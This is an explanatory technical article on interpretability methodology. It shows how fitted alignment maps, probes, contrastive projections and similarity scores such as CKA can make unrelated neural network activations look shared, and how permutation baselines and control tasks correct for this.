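# How fitted alignment maps can create the appearance of shared representations in neural networks

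## Shared representations and the maps used to find them

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps, and the result of each intermediate step is a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. They often report that two different inputs, such as a sentence and its translation or a picture and its caption, share an internal representation. If a concept is represented in the same place regardless of wording, researchers who locate it using English prompts may be able to monitor or change it for Swahili prompts too.

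The raw activations for the two inputs rarely match. Researchers therefore fit a function, called an alignment map, that converts the activations into coordinates where they can compare or exchange them, and they report the match they find there. Because they chose this function from a very large set for giving a good match, the result may partly reflect the network and partly reflect how the map was chosen.

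### One sum in two formats

A language model might answer "3 + 4" in one run and "three plus four" in another. In each run, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a vector called the activation, or hidden state. Google's Gemma4-12B-it has 48 layers, and each activation contains 3,840 numbers. For arithmetic, the most useful activation is usually the one at the last position, just before the model writes its answer. We call this activation h.

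A direction in this space is a vector u of length one, and the dot product u·h measures how far h extends along it. If u·h increases linearly with the sum as the inputs run from "1 + 1" to "9 + 9", then the sum lies along a linear direction. Much interpretability work assumes that networks store their variables this way, though Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that some people criticize this assumption.

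A language model may not treat numerals and number words alike. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 language models additions and subtractions of two- and three-digit numbers. The median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals and 36.4% in English words. Yet *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) had reported that a model's hidden states for an expression in numerals resemble those for the same expression in English. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that BERT, an older language model, places "3" and "three" in separate regions, but the numbers from one to nine seem to keep a similar arrangement within each. Whether this counts as a shared representation depends on whether sharing requires the same region or only a similar arrangement.

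### What "shared" can mean

The weakest claim is that both activations contain information about the sum, meaning that someone could work out 7 from either of them. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different fields talk about representation, treats this as the least restrictive notion, under which any internal state that depends statistically on something represents it. This standard is easy to meet, since the text "three plus four" already contains the sum in this sense before the network processes it.

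A stronger claim is that the coordinates are shared, so the same direction u yields 7 on both "3 + 4" and "three plus four" without adjustment.

The strongest claim is that later layers use the sum from that place to compute the answer for both inputs. Baker and colleagues point out that a state can hold relevant information in a convenient format and still go unused. Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise require that the system use the information for its task, and they add that the state must be able to misrepresent, meaning that it could hold the wrong value.

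A toy example shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose an activation had only two entries, and the network wrote the sum into the first entry for digits and into the second for words. Then "3 + 4" gives (7, 0) and "three plus four" gives (0, 7). Both vectors contain the sum, and a 90-degree rotation maps the digit vectors exactly onto the word vectors for every possible sum. But if the next layer reads only the first entry, it gets 7 from the digits and 0 from the words, so the network doesn't use the two vectors in the same way even though the rotation aligns them perfectly. If the network instead wrote both sums into the second entry, the coordinates would agree exactly, but the next layer would not read either sum.

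Two inputs share a representation in the full sense only if the network encodes the same variable in the same form and at the same place for both, and reads it the same way.

### Why researchers fit maps at all

Shared representations can also be tested without a map, by checking whether the same neurons, the network's individual units, produce the answer in both formats. de Varda and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 1% for each format. Of the units on either the numeral list or the English-word list, 14.5% were on both. Two random lists of that size would share about 0.5%, so the overlap is well above chance but far from complete. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama-3 models and found a small set of neurons common to all three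 formats. Copying those neurons' values from a run that succeeded in one format into a run that failed in another corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

Still, a network has no need to keep one variable on one neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only when both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute

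h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. It gets all four cases right. Now suppose that h₁ stores the first input. Run the network on (0, 1) and overwrite h₁ with its value from (1, 1), which is 0.60. The total comes to 1.54 and the output is "false", although a network whose first input had changed to 1 should output "true".

The guess failed because each neuron mixes both inputs. The mixing is a rotation by 20 degrees, so rotating the pair of values back by 20 degrees separates the inputs again. Swapping the first of the rotated coordinates and then rotating forward gives a total of 1.88, which is the correct answer, "true". The network holds the variable in a basis that doesn't line up with any single neuron. In a real network, researchers don't know the angle in advance, so they search for it by fitting.

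### Maps fitted to activations, labels and pairs

What a researcher fits the map to decides how it can go wrong. Procrustes alignment uses the activations alone. Stack the activations for many numeral sums as the rows of a matrix X, and those for the same sums in words as the rows of Y, so that "3 + 4" and "three plus four" occupy the same row. Then find the rotation or reflection Q that brings the two closest:

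minimise ‖XQ − Y‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I.

The solution can be computed directly. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which aligns other languages with English, centres both sets of vectors, factors the matrix XᵀY into UΣVᵀ (its singular value decomposition), and sets Q = UVᵀ. This Q preserves distances and angles, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes, so a close fit on enough data means that the two clouds of points have the same shape. It isn't evidence that they have the same coordinates, because the fit would be equally close if the network had rotated one cloud by any angle. The calculation also doesn't use the network's output. A rotation in 3,840 dimensions has about 7.4 million adjustable parameters, and fitted maps can match even unrelated data, so the size of the leftover error means little without a comparison. Hu and colleagues base their argument on such a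 comparison. When they aligned number representations across tasks, with a scale and a shift added to the rotation, the error averaged about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after they shuffled which number was which.

A probe uses labels. It is a small model that predicts a property of the input, here the sum y, from the activation. A linear probe has a weight matrix W and an offset b, and the researcher chooses them to

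minimise the average of −log p(y | h), where p = softmax(Wh + b),

softmax being the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Success shows that the information is present and that a function of this kind can extract it. Failure is harder to interpret. Earlier work had suggested that language models' own number representations are unreliable, but *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports near-perfect recovery from models of 1 to 72 billion parameters once the probe has a suitable form.

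The inputs used to train the probe also matter. Naganna and colleagues trained separate linear probes for symbols, word problems and code, and each could recover the answer at the last position from a consistent layer onward. This is evidence that the representations share information. Testing whether they share coordinates would require training the probe on expressions like "3 + 4" and applying it, unchanged, to phrases like "three plus four".

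A contrastive projection uses pairs. The researcher trains two maps, one for each kind of input, into a new space where matched items lie close together and unmatched items far apart. Write aᵢ for the projected numeral version of sum i and bᵢ for the projected word version, both scaled to length one. The usual objective is to

maximise the average of log [ exp(aᵢ·bᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(aᵢ·bⱼ/τ) ],

together with the same expression with a and b exchanged. The constant τ sets how sharply the objective penalises near misses. The score is then retrieval: how often the nearest word vector to a given numeral vector is its true partner. Any feature that identifies the partner will raise that score. "3 + 4" and "three plus four" agree on both operands as well as on the sum, so a projection could pair them perfectly through the operands, in a network that never adds anything.

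Singh, He and Linzen (2026) show in *A failure of Imagination* that retrieval can succeed even when a model doesn't use the correspondence between text and images. They paired short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums with the resulting pictures, and trained linear projections from language models' activations and from an image encoder into a common space of 1,536 dimensions. Retrieval in the middle layers was clearly better than chance and better than a control with a randomly initialised language model. But models with vision training did no better than their text-only counterparts, and they counted shapes far less accurately from the program text than from the picture.

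### Swapping activations and scoring the output

Patching experiments test whether activations affect the model's output. The researcher runs the model on a base input, here "three plus four", and replaces some of its activation with values from a run on a source input. The source input must have a different answer, as "2 + 6" does. With "3 + 4", the output would be 7 whether or not the copied values had any effect.

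Whole-state patching replaces the entire activation h_b at one site with the source's h_s. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, stress that the procedure learns nothing and transfers only what the network computed at that site. Patching the last position after the last layer forces the model to answer 8, because nothing else feeds the output. This would happen however differently the model had handled digits and words until then. At earlier layers, other positions still carry "three" and "four", so the result is not guaranteed.

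Subspace patching copies only a part:

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

The columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors, and multiplying by PPᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. If P has a single column u, the patched activation takes its value of u·h from the source and everything else from the base.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, trains P. It belongs to a framework called causal abstraction, in which a network implements an algorithm if the two respond alike to matching interventions. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model stores each operand and then adds them. Replacing the first operand of "three plus four" (the base) with that of "2 + 6" (the source) should then give 2 + 4 = 6, an answer that neither run would produce by itself. DAS rotates both runs' activations, replaces the chosen base coordinates with the source's,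 rotates back, and lets the rest of the network run. Over many such pairs, it adjusts the rotation by gradient descent to move the output toward the expected answer, while the network's weights stay frozen.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patched runs whose output matches the algorithm's prediction. Studies count matches differently. Tanyel and Ayvaz count a pair as a match when the patched model ranks the source's answer above the base's, whereas *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to write out the complete number. On a yes-or-no task, guessing gives an IIA of about one half.

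In their main test, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation (equal in both pairs or unequal in both). For the hypothesis that the network computes each pair's equality separately, the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached an IIA of 0.60. DAS reached 1.00, measured on the same examples used to train its rotation.

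People understandably take a successful swap as a sign of sharing, because it appears to test both the coordinates and their use. Suppose a coordinate from the digit run is put into the word run, and the later layers, still processing words, produce the answer that fits the new value. The source's coordinate has then stood in for the base's. A probe cannot show this, because nothing in the network depends on what the probe predicts.

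Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt about what the coordinate holds. Geiger and colleagues also studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". A second rotation inside that subspace split it almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the network had stored the words, and the relation between them was the researchers' interpretation.

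Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a linear probe learns from activations alone, whereas DAS learns from how the swap changes the output. A high DAS score therefore reflects the same quantity that training increased. The swap can also produce its effect through a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trace this possibility through earlier work.

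### Dividing the credit

Results from Juan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the two contributions. They gave Gemma4-12B-it additions and subtractions either as text or as an image of the same expression. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, DAS found a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 that controlled the answer, with an IIA between 69.3% and 86.2%. Keeping the operation fixed, they then patched between image prompts using the text subspace, and between text prompts using the image subspace. On a scale where a random subspace scores 0% and the condition's own subspace scores 100%, the other format's subspace scored 53.2%, so the coordinates for text and images agree only in part.

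Next they fitted a Procrustes-style rotation to map changes in one condition's coordinates to changes in the other's. The score rose to 71.8%, and to 91.4% with one overall scale factor. Rescaling without rotation gave 0.6%, and random rotations failed. The test used expressions left out of the fitting, and a rotation in 22 dimensions has only 231 adjustable parameters, so it is hard to attribute the result to a flexible map alone.

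Two activations may also look alike merely because the model is about to print the same digit, as with "3 + 4" and "three plus four." So Juan and colleagues removed the nine directions in each subspace that line up with the output layer's choice of digit. After alignment, the remaining 13 directions still identified an unseen number from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random subspaces of the same size.

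They conclude that text and image share a geometry but not a set of coordinates, which seems fair. Yet the increase from 53.2% to 91.4% came from a rotation that the researchers supplied, and the experiment gives no evidence that the network applies it itself. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the wider field, distinguishes measuring how similar two systems' representations are from bridging them, which means bringing them into a common space. A bridge can be useful whether or not the network has one of its own. But when a bridge is used as evidence of shared representations, a high score doesn't show how much of the reported match comes from the network and how much from the fit.

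## What proofs and simulations show about fitting maps to unrelated activations

Researchers can directly measure what a fitted map contributes by fitting it to unrelated activations, because any match must then come from the fit. Linear algebra shows when such a fit is perfect, and simulations show how the fit changes as researchers add data or restrict the map.

### Linear maps fit any small set of pairs

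The source activations x₁, …, xₙ, each a vector with d entries, are the rows of a matrix X, and their targets are the corresponding rows of a matrix Y. A linear map W fits all n pairs exactly if XW = Y.

Suppose the sources are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then the n × n matrix XXᵀ has an inverse, and we can write down a solution:

W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y, because XW = XXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y = Y.

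This works whatever Y contains. The targets could be activations for the correct translations, for the wrong sentences, or just random numbers.

Suppose the sources are linearly dependent, for example because x₃ = x₁ + x₂. Every linear map sends x₃ to the sum of the images of x₁ and x₂, so an exact fit requires y₃ = y₁ + y₂, which most sets of targets violate. An exact linear fit therefore exists for every set of targets if and only if the sources are linearly independent. This requires n ≤ d, because a d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors.

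The arithmetic example has 81 expressions, from "1 + 1" to "9 + 9", and each of Gemma4-12B-it's activations has 3,840 entries. If the 81 numeral activations are linearly independent, some linear map sends them exactly to the activations for the same expressions written in words. Another linear map fits just as exactly when the pairs are shuffled, for example with "3 + 4" matched to "nine plus two". Contrastive projections can also fit arbitrary pairings when they have enough dimensions.

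Once n exceeds d, the fit is no longer exact, but it worsens gradually as n grows. With random sources and targets, the best linear map still accounts for about d/n of the variance in the pairs used to fit it, or about half when there are twice as many pairs as dimensions.

### Rotations nearly do

A rotation has much less freedom, because it cannot change lengths or angles. If XQ = Y for a rotation or reflection Q, then

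YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

The entry of XXᵀ in row i and column j is the inner product xᵢ·xⱼ, so an exact fit is possible only if the two sets have the same inner products. If they do, every weighted sum of the sources has the same length as the matching sum of the targets, so sending each xᵢ to yᵢ preserves lengths and extends to a rotation or reflection of the whole space.

When no rotation fits exactly, how closely the best one fits still depends only on the inner products. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) proves that the error left after the best rotation equals the Bures distance between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, an established measure of how far apart two such matrices are.

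This gives little protection against spurious matches in high dimensions, because sets of unrelated random vectors have nearly the same inner products. If every entry is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the squared length of a vector is about d, give or take √(2d), and the inner product of two different vectors is about 0, give or take √d. For d = 4,096, these values are 4,096 ± 91 and 0 ± 64. The vectors in each set are therefore nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and one set of perpendicular vectors of equal length can be rotated onto another.

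### A hundred unrelated pairs in 4,096 dimensions

When n is much smaller than d, the best rotation leaves a squared error of about (n + 1)/(2d) of the targets' total squared length. For 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, that is 1.2%. The table compares the rotation with the linear solution above, on the fitted pairs and on new pairs drawn in the same way.

| | Linear map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, fitted pairs | 0% | 1.2% |
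| Average cosine with the target, fitted pairs | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Squared error, new pairs | 102.5% | 200% |
| Cosine with the target, new pairs | 0 ± 0.016 | 0 ± 0.016 |

On the fitted pairs, both maps place every source closest to its own partner, so retrieval is perfect. With 100 new pairs, retrieval succeeds about once in a hundred tries. Always guessing zero would give a squared error of 100% on these pairs, which is lower than either map's error.

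The reason is that 100 sources span only a 100-dimensional part of the space. On average, a new vector has 2.4% of its squared length in that part, and the fitted pairs give no information about where the other 97.6% should go. Many rotations fit the pairs equally well but differ on the rest of the space. Neuroscientists face an extreme version of this problem when they align brain scans that have a few hundred observations of about 200,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels). *Procrustes analysis for high-dimensional data* (Andreella and Finos, 2020) proves that the calculation can be reduced to matrices with only as many rows and columns as there are observations, and chooses among the tied solutions by adding a preference for rotations consistent with brain anatomy.

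Real activations are less evenly spread than these random vectors. A few directions often account for most of the variance, so two unrelated sets can have quite different inner products, and a rotation will fit them less well than it fits the random vectors. The result for linear maps doesn't change, because it requires only independence.

### How much similarity chance produces

Some similarity measures don't fit a map but have the same problem because they use the same inner products. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which centres the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ and computes the cosine between them as if each were one long vector. It equals 1 when the centred matrices agree up to an overall scale. As the dimension grows with n fixed, both XXᵀ and YYᵀ approach a multiple of the identity, and CKA approaches 1 whether or not the activations are related.

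Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, work out this baseline. They show that the chance value of CKA is of order d/n, so a wider network looks more similar to everything else on the same test set. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all shufflings of the pairs:

chance CKA = √(r_X · r_Y) / (n − 1).

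Here r_X and r_Y are participation ratios, which estimate how many directions carry the variance in each set. They are more useful than raw width because a layer with 4,000 entries may vary mainly along 50 directions. For the random vectors above, the formula gives about d/(n + d), so a hundred unrelated pairs in 4,096 dimensions have a CKA of about 0.98.

The inflation also occurs when the vectors really are related. Gröger and colleagues consider pairs of vectors that each draw half of their variance from a common source. Their CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data, but with any fixed number of samples it rises toward 1 as the number of dimensions grows.

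Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is the share of an input's k closest inputs that are the same in both networks. For n inputs, its chance value is k/(n − 1) regardless of width, or just under 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs. Canonical correlation analysis finds linear combinations of each network's activations that correlate with each other. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, a weighted form of this method, by contrast, came close to its maximum on unrelated data once the width reached the number of samples, as expected from the exact-fit result for linear maps.

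### Calibrating a score by shuffling

If we know the chance value, we can subtract it. Formulas exist for only a few measures and depend on how researchers preprocess the data, so Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance value by permutation instead:

1. Compute the score on the true pairs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each source gets a random partner, and compute the score again. If the score involves a fitted map, refit the map. Repeat this at least 200 times.
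3. Put the true score and the shuffled scores in one list, sort it, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Subtract the threshold from the true score, and divide by the threshold's distance from the maximum possible score. Set negative results to zero.

A raw score of 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75 becomes a calibrated score of 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.26, so the lower raw score is stronger evidence. If the two sets are unrelated, the calibrated score exceeds zero at most 5% of the time.

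That guarantee holds only if every shuffled order is as likely as the true one when there is no relationship. Data recorded over time don't meet this condition, because neighbouring moments resemble each other and free shuffling destroys that resemblance. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), which compares networks trained on EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity, therefore shifts one whole sequence relative to the other, a stricter test that keeps the sequence's internal order. Sentences from the same document pose a similar problem. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling within groups or moving whole groups together.

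They first checked the method on synthetic data, using up to 4,096 samples and 2,048 dimensions. Raw scores for unrelated data rose with width on most measures, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. They then re-examined the best-known claim of this kind, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even when one processes images and the other text. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 images and their captions. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures use only four vision models.

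| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| CKA with an analytical bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in neighbour overlap remains almost unchanged, while the trends in measures based on distances or inner products weaken sharply. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly place the same inputs close to each other, but find little evidence that the models' overall geometry converges.

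Calibration removed much of the evidence that similarity grows with capability, but all 204 model pairs were still more similar than shuffled data on both the global and local measures.

### Picking the best layer

Researchers seldom know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they often compare them all and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers. If the chance scores for these pairs were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the scores are not independent and the highest score is inflated by less than this, but the inflation still grows with the number of layers.

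The remedy is to repeat the whole search after each shuffle. Researchers apply the same new order to every layer, record the highest score of any layer pair, and compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. In simulations with 2 to 128 unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that this removed the inflation, while calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not.

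You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, applied the procedure with 500 shuffles to the same 204 model pairs. They confirmed the result for neighbours and found a similar one for minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. They then gave a shared link less credit the more its length differed between the two networks. When a 10% difference in length cut the credit to about 0.39, only 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. Shi and colleagues doubt that the trees add much, because about 88% of the tree links that two networks share join an input to its nearest neighbour.

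Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the remedy. The chance value of CKA differs from layer to layer, and the threshold for the maximum follows the layer pair with the largest chance value, which may not be the pair that produced the real maximum. If larger models have some layers with a very high chance value, the threshold can rise faster with model size than the score does. Calibration changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85 among the LLaMA-1 models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 among the Pythia models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any of the four model families they tested.

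They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Their evidence is thin in places, since two of the four families had only three sizes each. Their explanation is also incomplete. They predicted that calibrating each LLaMA-1 layer pair before taking the maximum would not reverse the trend, but it did so too. When testing a fitted map, choosing the layer in advance or on separate data is safer than correcting for a search afterwards.

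### Recovering a correlation planted in advance

Fitting maps to unrelated data shows how they behave when there is no shared structure, but testing whether they measure shared structure accurately requires data with a known correlation. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of 64-dimensional vectors with known correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and tried to recover those correlations with different kinds of map. They fitted each map on 50,000 points and scored it on 10,000 others. The score was the average cosine between displacements, which measures how closely the two sets of vectors, once aligned, move in the same direction from one input to another.

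| Planted correlation | Rotation | Rotation with a scale for each dimension | Full linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| 0.5 | 0.496 | 0.553 | 0.588 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.907 |
| Average error, 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.004 | +0.038 | +0.063 |

The rotation recovers the planted correlation almost exactly. The more flexible maps overestimate it, and by a lot when the correlation is weak. With a planted correlation of 0.1, the full linear map gives 0.151. A single overall scale factor makes no difference because it doesn't change a cosine.

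Overfitting cannot explain these scores, because they come from points that were not used to fit the maps, where overfitting would lower the score. A more likely cause is that some dimensions match better than others. For example, if one dimension has a correlation of 0.2 and another has none, a rotation has to keep both at full size, and the cosine is near their average, 0.1. A map that can rescale the dimensions will shrink the uncorrelated one to nothing, which raises the cosine to about 0.14.

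So held-out data protect against a map that has memorised its pairs, but not against one that has learned which parts of the activations to ignore. The figure of 0.151 is a fair measure of how well we can predict one set from the other, but a poor measure of how similar the two sets are as they stand.

Rotations also did not make untrained networks look similar. When Shang and colleagues used rotations to align randomly initialised models, the displacement similarity on held-out inputs was close to zero.

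### When refusing to fit a map misleads

Unfitted comparisons can miss representations that are shared, so researchers shouldn't necessarily avoid fitting altogether or allow only rotations.

The simplest case is a network that computes its output as Wh from an activation h. Replacing h with Vh and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves every output unchanged. If V stretches some directions and shrinks others, no rotation will line up the original activations with the new ones. Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. Under ordinary gradient descent with unlimited data, none of 500 pairs of training runs reached their standard for agreement in CKA, although the runs had learned equivalent solutions. Agreement became reliable when training included weight decay, a penalty on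 large weights that singles out one version of the solution.

Superposition causes a larger and less obvious error. A network is in superposition when it stores more features than it has dimensions, so that the features overlap. If z is a list of n features, the activation is y = Az, which has only m entries, with m smaller than n. Two networks may hold the same features but pack them with different matrices A and B. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proves that with enough data, the CKA between the two networks depends only on AᵀA and BᵀB, that is, on the packing. If the two packings are random and independent, the score is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. Two networks that each pack the same 1,000 features into 100 dimensions would score about 0.09.

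The scores can even rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. In the simulations, two lightly compressed networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than two heavily compressed networks that shared all of them.

A more flexible linear map doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues also tried linear regression from one network to the other, and its score fell with compression in much the same way, because each network had discarded different combinations of the features. Sparsity makes recovery possible. If only k features are active at a time, a nonlinear method can usually reconstruct all of them once m exceeds roughly k·ln(n/k). With 10 of 1,000 features active, that is about 46 dimensions, so 100 would probably be enough. Liu and colleagues reconstructed the features with sparse autoencoders, networks that expand an activation into a long list of mostly inactive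 features. Alignment measured on the recovered features stayed near 1, even as alignment between the raw activations fell.

In that simulation, both autoencoders were trained with the same true features as their target. The result shows that the information was still there, but a researcher studying a real network has no such target. Autoencoders trained without it recovered only part of the lost alignment. In pretrained vision and language models, the recovered features also aligned better than the raw activations, which is consistent with superposition but doesn't prove it. Unlike a map fitted to pairs, each of these autoencoders can be trained on a single network without information about which inputs correspond, so it can't memorise the pairing.

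### A real match can still go unused

If a rotation fits well on new pairs and beats every shuffled version, the two sets of activations are related, but the test doesn't show what relates them. Activations for a sentence and its translation might match because both encode the meaning, or because long sentences tend to have long translations. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length would control for length, but every other explanation needs its own control.

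These tests also don't involve the rest of the network. The earlier toy network that wrote both sums into an entry the next layer didn't use would pass all of them.

Even in networks that use all of their activations, similarity scores do not reliably show whether two networks compute similar functions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies changes to a network's weights that alter its internal geometry but leave its outputs the same. Such changes can produce a larger range of similarity scores in wider networks, and the limits of that range do not depend on the function the network computes. When the test inputs are few enough to be linearly independent, the upper limit is 1, so a wide enough network can be made to score almost 1 against a network that computes an entirely different function.

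## Random labels and shuffled pairs as controls for probes and contrastive projections

Researchers can estimate what a probe contributes by refitting it on random labels, and can do the same for a contrastive projection using random pairs. How to interpret the result depends on exactly what they randomise.

### Random labels for words

If activations preserve the input, a probe with enough parameters and training data can learn any labelling of it. So a probe that tells nouns from verbs may have found a distinction the network makes, or may have identified each word and memorised its usual tag.

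Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they draw one tag at random, following the tags' real frequencies, and give it to every occurrence of that word. "Dog" might count as a past-tense verb in every sentence. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. For words missing from the training data, it has to guess. They then define

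selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, using 39,832 sentences.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes do almost equally well on the real task, but the largest is far better at memorising, so its extra 0.1 points are poor evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a nonlinear form. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Shrinking the hidden layer helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, did not reliably help.

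Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe and how much from the network, because a linear probe that can memorise 71% of random tags may not have memorised any of the real ones.

### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe on ELMo's second layer had an accuracy of 96.6%, slightly lower than on the first layer, but a higher selectivity, at 31.4. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which makes memorising easier there. If so, the control score depends partly on the layer being probed.

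Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) raised this as an objection in *Probing via Prompting*. They learned a prefix of 200 artificial tokens and placed it before the sentence, so that GPT-2 produced the tag itself without a separate probe. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 |
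|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

The prefix looks the worst by selectivity but the best by its performance on the untrained network, where it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag. To settle this, Li and colleagues also ran the control task on the untrained network. Accuracy dropped for every method, to 7.66% for the prefix and 35.76% for the linear probe. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should not have dropped when the network changed.

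They are right that control accuracy depends on both the probe and the network, but this doesn't show that the prefix learns little by itself. As they acknowledge, a prefix works by steering the network's own layers, and an untrained network may have nothing useful for it to steer.

### What the random labels leave in place

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This inference is reasonable only if the probe can use the same shortcuts with the random labels as with the real ones.

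*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a control probe can score well on test data by memorising words that also occur in the training data. In its tasks on the probability of short word sequences, no sequence occurs in both sets, so memorising sequences cannot help a probe predict either the real or the random values in the test set.

However, the control is a poor measure of a probe's capacity when the train-test split prevents memorising. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer from A to D to each question in a visual benchmark, and reports selectivity above 25 points at one position in the model and under 10 at another. If the test questions are new, a probe of any size can only guess their random letters, so control accuracy stays near 25% and selectivity only measures how far the real score exceeds chance.

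Probes can also use position as a shortcut. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from a model's written reasoning and copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and trained probes to predict this label. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only an activation's position in the chain.

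The experiment used two controls. The first gave all activations at the same position a single random label. The second shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen recovering activation above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over 25 tasks with LLaMA 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.836 for the real probes, 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. A position's success rate therefore explains only a little of the result, and the real probe beat the second control on every task in both models tested.

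The shuffle also mixes labels between questions, so a probe that recognised easy questions, where many activations recover the answer, would also beat this control. Shuffling labels within each question would test whether the probe does this.

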